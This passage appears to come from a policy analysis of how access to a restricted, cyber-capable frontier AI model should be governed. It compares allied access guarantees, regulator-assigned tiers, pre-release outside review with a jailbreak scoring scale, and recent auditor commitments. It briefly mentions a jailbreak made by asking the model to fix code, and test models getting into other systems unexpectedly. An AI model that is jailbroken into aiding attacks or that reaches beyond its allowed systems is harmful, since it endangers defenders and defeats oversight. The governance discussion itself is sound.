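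Giving everyone access would also bring back the problem that the restriction was meant to solve. But that doesn't mean the present queue is in the right order. Many of the first recipients already had large security teams, and having a commercial relationship with the developer or being based in the United States seems to have counted for more than how many people would be harmed if an organization's software failed.

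### Guaranteed access for allies

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A guarantee could require notice, or let essential defenders keep working during a dispute.

The main objection is that the government giving the guarantee would also be the one most likely to break it. It would want to cut off access in an emergency, when its allies would need the model most, and compensating them afterwards would not stop an attack. Guaranteeing access to many countries also creates more places from which access can leak.

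For this reason Woodward and Rogoyski would not rely on guarantees alone. They also suggest that countries run models on computers they control, share resources within a region, keep open-weight models in reserve and improve basic security. Running models locally would address CERT-In's worry about data. However, a developer that sends its strongest model's weights abroad has much less power to stop misuse, and attackers can get open weights on the same terms as everyone else. Few countries could train a leading model, since two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such systems.

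### Tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. In their scheme, MAIAM, anyone could use simple models for learning, stronger models for research would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these criteria give different tiers, the highest would apply. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as one already does for the technical rules of the internet.

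Toh and Jain compare three options. Developers can assign tiers quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Thresholds written into law have authority but are slow and crude. An independent body could apply technical judgement while being less influenced by the company's revenue.

A system goes in the highest tier that applies to it, so its declared purpose can't lower the tier that its capability requires. If the regulator tests the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 without safeguards, both versions seem to belong in the top tier, and the public loses Fable. If it tests each version with its safeguards on, Fable could fall into a lower tier, but the classification would then depend on filters that might fail the next week. The regulator would have to keep retesting, and it might have no control over a model whose weights someone publishes in another country.

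### Outside review before release

A more modest proposal leaves the release decision to the developer but has outsiders test the model and its safeguards first. The June executive order led to work on a voluntary version in the United States. At the end of July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it still unclear which models the framework would cover, how the review would work and whether it was really voluntary.

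Reviewers need an agreed way to judge what they find. After the directive, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It covers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low for added capability. But it required little more than asking the model to fix code, so it might score high for being easy to find. Somebody still has to decide how much each score counts and what total justifies taking a model away from its users.

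The usual objection to outside review is that the reviewer may not have enough independence or resources. The American testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report from November, says the centre has no permanent head and that officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could change or suppress its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI models.

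Secret rules also favor large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen the White House framework by September, but that open-source developers were mostly left out. A large company can design its next model to pass, while a small one has to guess what the framework requires. A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

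Outside review is probably the easiest of the three proposals to introduce, and it would test whether the safeguards work, which is the hardest claim to accept on the developer's word. It doesn't settle who should get access first, because a testing centre can measure how often a filter fails but has no special knowledge of which hospital or software project most needs early access. The people who run a country's emergency response teams and maintain its shared software know more about that, but so far neither the companies nor the White House has given them a formal say.

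### What governments and companies have decided since October

On 1 December, EU digital ministers called for more international cooperation on keeping AI under control. Hungary had already proposed that the leading AI companies be required to have independent evaluators working inside them, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. The ministers' statements were not binding.

Two days later, the Trump administration met six companies that had signed its AI accord, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor its models' safety. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

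An auditor hired by the company is less independent than one appointed by a regulator, but it can examine evidence that outsiders never see. The announced controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, as happened during tests in the summer. The announced deadlines don't cover which defenders may use a restricted model or how long everyone else has to wait.
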